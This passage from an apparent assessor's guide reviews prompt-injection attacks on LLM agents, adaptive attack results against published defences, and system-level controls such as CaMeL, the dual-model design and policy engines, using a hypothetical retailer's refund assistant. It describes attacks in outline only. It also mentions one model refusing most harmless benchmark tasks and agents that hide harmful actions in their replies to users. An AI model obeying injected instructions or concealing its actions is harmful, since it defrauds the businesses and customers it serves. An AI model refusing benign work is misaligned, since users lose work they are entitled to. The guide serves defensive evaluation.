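There are far too many possible answers to compute this directly, so the researchers look for a telltale word, or witness. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder", which is very unlikely to appear unless the model has answered the probe.

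Suppose an assessor runs ten such tests. With the probe in the instructions, the witness appears in eight answers, so the utility score is 80%. When the assessor moves the probe into the document, the witness still appears in six of those eight tests. The model kept instructions and data apart in the other two, so the empirical separation score is 25%. The supplier then retrains the model. The witness now appears in four tests when the probe is an instruction, and in none of those four when it is data. Separation has risen to 100%, but utility has dropped to 40% because the model ignores most of the instructions it should follow.

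Zverev and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. Across seven open models, fine-tuning raised average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but cut average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's separation from 20.8% to 95.3% with no loss of utility, though the model still followed probe instructions in the data in hundreds of the 9,160 tests. All these models are now obsolete, but the trade-off is a good reason to ask any supplier for both separation and utility scores.

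*ASIDE* uses the same separation test, which an assessor could run through the retailer's own prompt template because it needs only the model's answers. However, the probes are harmless, and nobody adjusted them to get past a particular model. A score of 95% means the model ignored 95% of these stray questions, but an attacker would look for wordings that it doesn't ignore.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

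Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested what happens when attackers do look. They released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues later presented it at the USENIX Security conference. They chose twelve published defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO, which searches automatically for a protective prompt.
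- **Training:** StruQ, MetaSecAlign (a later model in the SecAlign line) and Circuit Breakers.
- **Filtering:** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel and MELON.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, and the rest against prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

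Every attack followed the same loop: propose some text, score how close it came to succeeding, keep the best attempts, and use them to write better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose tokens. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its successes. Search attacks use a language model to rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. For the fourth method, the researchers invited people to attempt the attacks themselves.

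The search attack produced these results on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents:

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
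| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

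The successful texts were often mundane. One beat prompt sandwiching by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's. Repeating the user's request doesn't help in that case, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of carrying out that request.

These attackers had ample computing power, which a real attacker might lack, and the search against detectors received the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing a retailer would never see. But half of the successful searches in the table needed no more than a few dozen queries. Against MELON on another model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

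The human competition weakens the objection further. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, without being told which defences they faced, and broke every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, people collectively succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. Much of that lead came from the number of people competing. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

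### Defences from 2026

Nasr and colleagues argue from earlier research on image recognition that training gives real robustness only if the attacks adapt during training. *IH-Challenge*, which Nasr also co-wrote, trains GPT-5-Mini in this way. To test the result, OpenAI paid 127 people to refine attacks by hand, usually with a $510 bounty on each combination of system and task type. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the retrained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the model also checked each answer. They made 52 attempts per task against the retrained model, compared with 33 against the original.

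That is a real improvement under a serious test, but the test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. An automated attacker that kept learning against the finished model also became steadily more successful.

PIPETTE, a defence developed by He and colleagues, trains an agent on a wide variety of attack strategies and teaches it to check that each action serves the user's request. The researchers ran two search attacks, each with up to about 250 attempts, on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The higher of the two success rates fell from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b and from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B. However, the attacking model was small, and its prompts contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Given how much MELON's attackers gained from knowing the defence, an informed attacker could probably exceed 10%.

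MetaSecAlign's results also vary greatly between tests. Search attacks by He and colleagues succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter version, while Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against a 70-billion-parameter version. The models differ, so the strength of the attacker may not explain the whole gap, but a buyer shown only the lower figure would get a much more favourable impression of the defence than one shown both.

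*MINE* (2026) tests its own defence, which removes suspicious passages from a document, against an attack written with full knowledge of the algorithm. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on another.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the best prompt injection results for a commercial product. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode, which scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without these safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the retailer buys access to the model and builds its own assistant, the 3.7% figure is more relevant, because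 the zero depended on the product's safeguards as well as the model. However, the 3.7% was measured on browsing web pages rather than answering email.

### Whether these controls deserve credit

Security programmes have long given credit for measures that make attacks harder without stopping them, such as spam filters. PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries an attacker needed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the human competition, MELON cut the share of submissions that worked against one version of the same model from 11.1% to 0.4%. Many attackers will also copy a known injection and never adapt it. An assessor who gave these controls no credit would have to rate a model that obeys such injections a third of the time the same as one that hardly ever does.

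However, an attacker who rehearses in private can make the extra attempts unseen, and some defences may not make attacks any harder. In one of the competition's challenges, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, although the mix of attackers may have differed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations guarding secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

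Some attacks also contain no instruction that a model could rank as lower priority or a detector could flag. *PIArena* (2026) warns that when the attacker's aim resembles the real task, an attack can consist entirely of false information. The coat buyer's fake warehouse email is an example. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could refund the £180 after reading it.

Assessors should give model-level controls credit for making a successful attack less likely, but should never accept them as a reason to give a model privileges whose misuse the organisation could not tolerate. For the retailer, a good adaptive test result could help justify the refund tool if the owner also limits the number of refunds, since that would cap the loss. It could not justify letting the assistant look up any customer's account, because one successful email could expose many people. The assessor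 can tell these cases apart by assuming that the control fails for a single email and tracing that email's path on the map.

The assessor also has to compare results with and without the control before giving credit for it. If the retailer's assistant resists 95% of adaptive attacks with a detector and 94% without it, the assessor should give the detector very little credit, even though the overall rate is high.

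### Warning signs in a supplier's evidence

Testing with a fixed set of attacks makes a system look more secure than it is. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences on Qwen3-4B and finds that the average worst-case attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. If a supplier says its testing was adaptive, the assessor should ask whether the attackers knew how the defence worked or only saw whether each attempt succeeded.

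A large number of attacks is not much better evidence, because thousands of them may be rewordings of one trick. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on attacks from two automated tools, one of which supplied 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. Under the worst of three new attacks, it was hijacked on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other model. The difference was only eight tasks out of 40, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. A supplier should be able to say how many distinct strategies its testers tried.

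No test can support a claim that a control stops all injections. At most, a test can "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. Even if one injection in a hundred succeeded, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be unsurprising. A supplier that claims to stop all injections has either misunderstood its evidence or hopes the buyer will misunderstand it.

Evidence is also suspect if it omits how much legitimate use a control blocks, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A detector can also leave performance on clean text intact but prevent the agent from finishing legitimate tasks during an attack. In tests by He and colleagues, PromptGuard did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance on clean tasks. When attacks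 used the forged chat markers, PromptGuard held their success rate to 0.2%, but the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks, compared with 58% for PIPETTE. A retailer using such a detector could fail to answer a customer's genuine complaint because it quotes a suspicious email.

Results may not carry over from one product to another, even with the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. The retailer's assistant reads emails and attachments, so neither figure can replace testing the assistant itself.

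A report's summary may be more favourable than its detailed results. Anthropic highlighted that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both claims can be true because a system card contains many tests. An assessor should start with the test closest to the system under review.

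## Judging controls enforced outside the model

OWASP opens its 2026 list of top risks for LLM applications with advice to plan for model-level controls failing. According to *OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10*, a post by the security company Mend.io, the project leads tell developers to build the system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes the goal as a limited "blast radius", meaning the damage one successful attack can do.

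Ordinary code outside the model enforces system-level controls, such as permission checks and network blocks, so an assessor can test them without attacking the model. For the retailer's refund tool, the assessor calls it directly with the arguments an attacker would want and checks whether the code refuses. The same call should get the same result every time, so a pass or a fail means what it does in conventional software. It takes more effort to find out which harms the code covers and how much legitimate work it blocks.

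### Two models and a controller

The best-known design of this kind comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It splits the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

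1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so, without showing the privileged model the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

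An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't cause a tool call, because the only model with tools never reads it. The one exception Willison allows is that the privileged model may receive output that code can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

The protection disappears if a developer passes the summary itself to the privileged model, perhaps to help it choose the next step. Willison worried about mistakes like this and called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. To catch such mistakes, an assessor should check the privileged model's logged input for text that came from outside.

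The design also has a flaw that Willison had not noticed. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) relays an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and a hidden sentence in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

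### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's answer is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which tracks where each value came from. It handles the request about Bob in four stages.

1. **Plan.** The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the notes, extracts the document's name and the address, fetches the document and sends it.
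2. **Isolated reading.** When the program needs something from the notes, it calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
3. **Labels.** A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from others, so it knows that the address came from the notes.
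4. **Policy check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. A policy for email might require that the recipient already has permission to read the document. The attacker's address fails this check, and the system can block the email or ask the user.

The notes cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the program opened them. The policy check covers the values that the notes can still influence.

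CaMeL works only when the user's request can be trusted, as when an employee gives instructions to an assistant. It doesn't suit the retailer's inbox, where the request and the untrusted text are the same email.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Most published results for CaMeL come from AgentDojo. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published figures for GPT-4o with its own measurements of the undefended model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. It runs CaMeL inside each agent, with no policies.

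| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 54% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, several agents | 78% | 38% | 36% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, several agents | 76% | 42% | 25% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, several agents | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5, several agents | 91% | 84% | 1.5% | 0% |

The task figures are for runs without attacks, and the Fable 5 figures exclude tasks the model refused. It refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

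GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL, but Fable 5's completion rate fell by only 7 percentage points. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds it needs a second one, it can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these cases.

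Policies can reduce the number of tasks a system completes much more than the fixed plan does. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that, across four recent models, CaMeL completed only 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack suite with policies on, compared with 13 to 17 with them off. But turning policies off also removes protection. In tests described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), attacks in one category succeeded in 138 of 141 trials against CaMeL without policies, and none succeeded with them. AgentDojo's standard attacks probably miss this weakness because many of them try to trigger an extra action, which the fixed plan already prevents.

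A supplier could therefore truthfully quote the task completion of one configuration and the security of the other. The assessor should ask for both results from the configuration the customer will run. Even then, the results depend on the setup. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

A better reason to trust CaMeL than the zeros in the table is that an attacker can't get past it merely by rewording an injection, provided the policies are correct. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo*. CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, though on four of the five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. The zeros are weaker evidence because Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got an attack success rate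 of 0% on AgentDojo with a second language model that simply removed suspicious text from tool results, and GPT-4o still completed 74% of its tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

Running costs also rise. In a test on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL averaged 93,700 tokens per task attempt, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded.

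Some newer systems reduce task completion less. In *Sapien* (2026), an agent using a policy engine completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy. The engine generates a policy for each task, so an assessor should find out how the generator works and what it reads. Three defences in the *CapLite* comparison that write their own security rules completed more tasks under attack than *CapLite* did, but they let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks.

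A supplier may also describe a defence as system-level when a model still makes part of the decision. DRIFT, for example, restricts an agent's tool calls but also uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. The assessor should treat the language model's judgement as a model-level control.

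### Six patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate version of an idea that developers can often apply more simply. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Utility it gives up | What an injection can still do |
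|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests the developers did not foresee | Cause the wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't change the planned list of actions | Tasks where the next step depends on the last result | Alter the content of a planned action, such as an email's text |
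| Map-reduce | A model reading one document can't affect how the system handles the others | Tasks that need free text from several documents together | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Plans that depend on what the text says | Corrupt a stored value |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted data can't rewrite the program | Steps that the program did not anticipate | Corrupt a value that the program uses |
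| Context-minimisation | The user's wording can't affect the final reply, because the system deletes it first | Replies that respond to details in the request | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute design. For a CV-screening system, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce or the dual-model design. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each CV and returns only a number, and ordinary code sorts the numbers. A sentence hidden in a CV could still get its author an undeserved score of 95, but it couldn't lower other applicants' scores or reveal their details.

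An assessor can also use the table to quickly check a supplier's claim. If a supplier says its product uses plan-then-execute, the assessor can ask whether an injection could change the text of a planned email. It could, and a supplier that says otherwise has misunderstood its own design.

### Rebuilding the retailer's assistant

The retailer's assistant has no trusted request to base a plan on, so the developers have to write the plan. One possible design combines the action-selector, dual-model and context-minimisation patterns.

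1. A quarantined model reads the email and nothing else. It returns one category from a fixed list (refund, delivery, returns policy, cancellation or other) and an order number if it finds one. Code rejects anything that does not fit the expected format.
2. The code discards the email's text. It sends a standard reply to the address registered for that order, with a link to sign in on the retailer's website.
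3. If the customer signs in and confirms the request, the code looks up the order and decides whether to act.
4. Emails in the "other" category go to staff.

The refund decision takes only a few lines:

```
def may_refund(order, account, amount):
    return (
        order.customer_id == account.id
        and order.return_scanned
        and not order.refunded
        and 0 < amount <= min(order.price_paid, 200)
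    )
```

The system identifies the customer's account from the sign-in, and the warehouse's own system records whether a return has arrived. The model supplies none of the facts that determine whether the customer gets a refund. An attacker who fully controlled the model could still obtain a refund only for a customer who had signed in, asked for one and was due it.

This design closes all four paths on the retailer's map. The stranger who asks for twenty customers' addresses gets nothing, because the lookup no longer accepts an email address from the model. The coat buyer's fake warehouse email fails because nobody scanned a returned coat. The assistant no longer saves free-text notes, so it can't store the false pre-approval. It can't send phishing messages either, because it sends only standard text. The design also satisfies the privilege-drop rule, since a signed-in customer could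 use the website to do everything the assistant can do.

The retailer gives up some convenience in return. A customer who wants to keep a coat that arrived torn and get a partial refund has to wait for a clerk. The retailer should sort a few hundred past emails into the five categories before committing to this design. If most fall under "other", the assistant will save little work.

The assessor can now test the refund tool by calling it directly, without the model. The calls should request refunds for another customer's order, an order with no return, and an order that has already been refunded. The assessor should also send two valid requests for the same order at the same moment. If both read the order before either marks it as refunded, the retailer pays twice. This is a conventional bug that developers can fix and close.

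### Sandboxes, outgoing traffic and credentials

Some products can't give up as much flexibility as the retailer's assistant does. An agent that writes and runs code needs a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network connections it can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that answers questions about a company's data by writing database queries and Python programs. They judge that running the Python in a sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, and the sandbox keeps a malicious program away from the company's live systems. The agent can still reveal confidential data in its charts and answers, because it has to show its results.

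Limits on outgoing traffic have the same weakness if they cover only the type of connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email. An injected instruction can make the system send sensitive data in a plausible message, which the network rule will allow. The check also has to cover the recipient and the data. Willison would also restrict links and images to approved web addresses on sites that will not pass on data hidden in the address.

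An assessor can test a sandbox's network limits from inside it by trying to connect to an outside server, look up an unapproved domain name and load an image from an unknown address. These tests don't require a language model. If one of the attempts succeeds, an attacker who gains control of the agent can probably use the same route.

Broad credentials can undo these restrictions, so least privilege applies here too. The retailer's payment credential should permit only refunds, and the refund code should hold it where the model can't read it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list advises developers to assume outsiders can discover system prompts and tool definitions, and to keep passwords and tokens out of them. The assessor should also try each credential without going through the tool, to see whether it permits more than the tool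 does.

### Human approval

Suppliers often add human approval to cover whatever the code does not. Approval is partly a system-level control, because code can hold an email until somebody clicks a button, but whether this protects anyone depends on the person who clicks.

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would "learn to click 'OK' to everything as fast as possible". The CaMeL researchers list user fatigue as a limitation of their system. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while tired from jet lag. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices in apps, and warn that people who find requests annoying may stop reading them. This evidence makes approval fatigue very plausible, but it comes from an anecdote and from research outside AI agents, so the retailer can't use it to estimate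 what share of malicious drafts its clerks would approve.

The retailer can measure for itself what share of bad drafts its clerks approve. Over a month, the assessor could slip 40 harmless but clearly wrong drafts into the clerks' normal queue, some with a stranger's address and some with another customer's order. If the clerks approve ten, they miss 25%. The test should run on busy afternoons as well as quiet mornings. Even if clerks catch nine bad drafts in ten, a persistent attacker who causes 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming each decision is independent.

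Even a careful reviewer can approve an invisible attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe injections that hide confidential data in an email using characters that do not appear on screen. Approving actions by voice is harder still because the user has to listen to each one.

The approval request should show facts that code has taken from the retailer's records, such as the registered address, the price paid and the warehouse scan, because a summary written by the model may repeat the attacker's story. Sending people fewer requests should also help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes policies that always permit actions without significant consequences, which leaves people more time to review the rest. Willison is wary of going further and letting a system learn which actions are safe to approve automatically, because attackers look for the cases it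 gets wrong.

### What enforcement leaves open

Code can restrict where an email goes more easily than it can check whether the contents are true. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. The plan fixes the action and the recipient, but a prompt injection in a calendar entry can still rewrite the message. The manager would then receive a false schedule from a colleague's real address.

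This problem can cost more when the system makes payments. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the account number has to come from the file, which an attacker may have written. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's own evaluation included a successful attack in which a document directed a payment, and that CaMeL's developers considered the case outside their threat model. Several other systems that track data flow also have trouble with such cases. A company can reduce this risk with a conventional control, such as a list of approved suppliers and their bank details.

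Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine an assistant that may only search for files and move them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. The risk grows with the freedom the user's request gives the agent. In one trial in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. With no policies switched on, an attacker who wrote the file could choose any of those tools without altering the program.

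Controls that work for each agent may fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled the text correctly as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the extra email. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It stopped every attack in their benchmark, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell from 73% to 66%. A map like the retailer's therefore needs a separate row for each message between agents.

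Policies can also be wrong. *SPA* (2026) points out that guarantees based on detailed policies depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. The programming tool Cursor had a flaw of this kind, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-22708. Cursor could run commands from an approved list without asking the user, but some commands built into the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, bypassed the check. Injected text could use them to change settings that approved commands relied on, making those commands do something harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of a similar risk with `find`, a standard search command that can also run code on every file it finds. An assessor should ask what each approved command can do with unusual options or altered settings, because its name may make it sound much safer than it is.

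Rules that examine one call at a time may miss harm that builds up. A policy that caps each refund at £200 would allow fifty refunds of £180 unless it also kept count. Nikolaou and colleagues address part of this problem by checking CaMeL's whole program before it runs. They write rules in temporal logic, which describes what must hold at every point in a program's run. One of their rules for payments is:

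AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so under this rule, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data. A program that breaks the rule never starts, which also avoids wasting computation on a partial run. Some facts become known only during the run, so CaMeL's own checks are still needed then. The method can also reject safe programs, because it checks more paths through a loop than the program would take.

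The labels can fail to record everything that influenced a value. Suppose a program sets a refund limit of £200 if an email mentions damage, and £50 otherwise. The developer wrote both numbers, so the interpreter may label the limit as trusted, even though the email determined which number applied. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits this weakness from CaMeL. An assessor reading a policy should therefore check what determines each value as well as where it came from.

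System-level controls are still worthwhile despite these gaps. People can read a policy, unlike a trained model, and a tester who finds a gap can usually show exactly which line to change. An assessor should give full credit only for the harms that the code can be shown to block, and should name the harms it does not block.

### Products and the Agent Control Standard

By late 2026 these designs had begun to move from research into products. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes agents that approve or deny access requests. The company's engineers decided that two layers were not enough for these decisions, so they divided the work among several agents with different clearance levels and put barriers between a compromised agent and the most important controls. This is the company's account of its own design, so a buyer should still ask for test results.

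Other companies have worked on a common way to attach policies to agents. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes the rules as currently scattered across system prompts, application code, classifiers and separate policy engines. It sets out how a policy should examine an agent's actions and how the surrounding software should enforce the policy's decision. Microsoft has built the specification into version 5.0 of its agent toolkit, AGT, and lists the agent company CrewAI as a partner.

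OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a different document with the same initials, defines the hooks that an agent platform should provide. Hooks are points where outside code can inspect an action and allow, change or stop it. The standard also defines how policies use those hooks, so that a company can apply the same rule on several platforms. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, a contributor's account of version 0.1.0, explains that if each security vendor builds controls only into its own product, those controls stop applying when an agent moves to another product. The standard covers records of what an agent did and a list of its components as well, which would help an assessor keep the inventory current.

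A supplier that mentions "ACS compliance" should say which document and version it means. Whichever it is, compliance shows only that the platform has places where a check can run. The retailer's assistant could provide every hook in the standard and still run a policy that approves any refund, so the assessor needs to read the policy and call the refund tool by hand.

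## Measuring attack success when results vary from run to run

Calling the refund tool by hand tests the code around the model, but one test is not enough where the model makes the decision. Suppose the retailer adopts only part of the redesign. Code now sends account details only to the customer's registered address, but the model still decides who gets a refund of up to £200. The owner needs to know how often a dishonest email will result in a refund.

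The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal divided by the total number of attempts. Two testers can get very different rates from the same system if they disagree about what counts as a success or an attempt. The assessor should therefore write down the procedure before sending the first attack:

1. Define the attacker's goal and access.
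2. Choose the scenarios.
3. Fix the system version and settings.
4. Repeat each attack, starting from the same state every time.
5. Grade each outcome by the action the system took.
6. Report the rate with its uncertainty.

### Goal, access and scenarios

The attack's goal should be an event that leaves a record. "Manipulate the assistant" is too vague to grade. A better goal is "the payment system records a refund for an order whose goods never came back", because anyone can check it against the payment log and the warehouse scans.

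Access means what the attacker can write, what they can see and how often they can try. The retailer's attacker has a genuine order, can send emails with attachments and can read the returns policy, but can't see the system prompt. Public tests often give attackers more access. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable as far as access goes, but a more inventive attacker could still do better.

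Real customers can also reply to the assistant, so the retailer needs at least one scenario in which the attacker responds to the first refusal. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports that attacks spread over several turns reached success rates as high as 92% in tests of eight open-weight models. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, recommends tracking resistance to such attacks as a separate metric.

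The other scenarios come from the map. Along with the exchange of several emails, the retailer might test a fake warehouse email, a forged quoted thread, a misleading file name and a false claim of damage. Ten wordings of each of these five scenarios, each run six times, make 300 attempts.

Results for each scenario matter as much as the total. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, showed this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo to attack an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. Getting the agent to run a malicious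 script worked often and could give an attacker a foothold for many other attacks. Data theft worked less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason.

### Fixing the version and the starting state

The assessor records the model version, its settings, the system prompt, the tool definitions and any filters. If a filter can send a request to a different model, the record has to include that model too. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a coding test in which attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. However, a safety classifier had sent most requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is a fair result for the combination that customers use, but it gives almost no evidence about Fable 5.1 alone.

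Settings can also change without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that some runs for earlier system cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models had reasoned before answering. The default had changed, and the test code had not set the option. An assessor can catch such mistakes by checking the settings in the logged requests instead of relying on the test plan.

Each attempt also needs to start from the same state. If the assistant has already refunded an order, code may block the next refund for a reason unrelated to the attack. A note saved during one run may help the attacker in another. The assessor restores the test accounts, orders and stored notes before every run, and runs each attempt at the same temperature as the live system.

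### Grading by the action taken

An assistant can tell a customer that it can't give refunds and still call the refund tool, or it can announce a refund it never made. The grader should therefore check whether a refund was paid before reading the reply.

Dziemian and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the final reply hid it from the user. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts passed the first check and about 53% of those also passed the second, so the reported attack success rate was 8.5%. Concealment matters when a user is watching and might intervene, but nobody watches the retailer's assistant, so a refund should count as a success whatever the reply contains. The figure equivalent to the retailer's success rate would therefore be the 16%.

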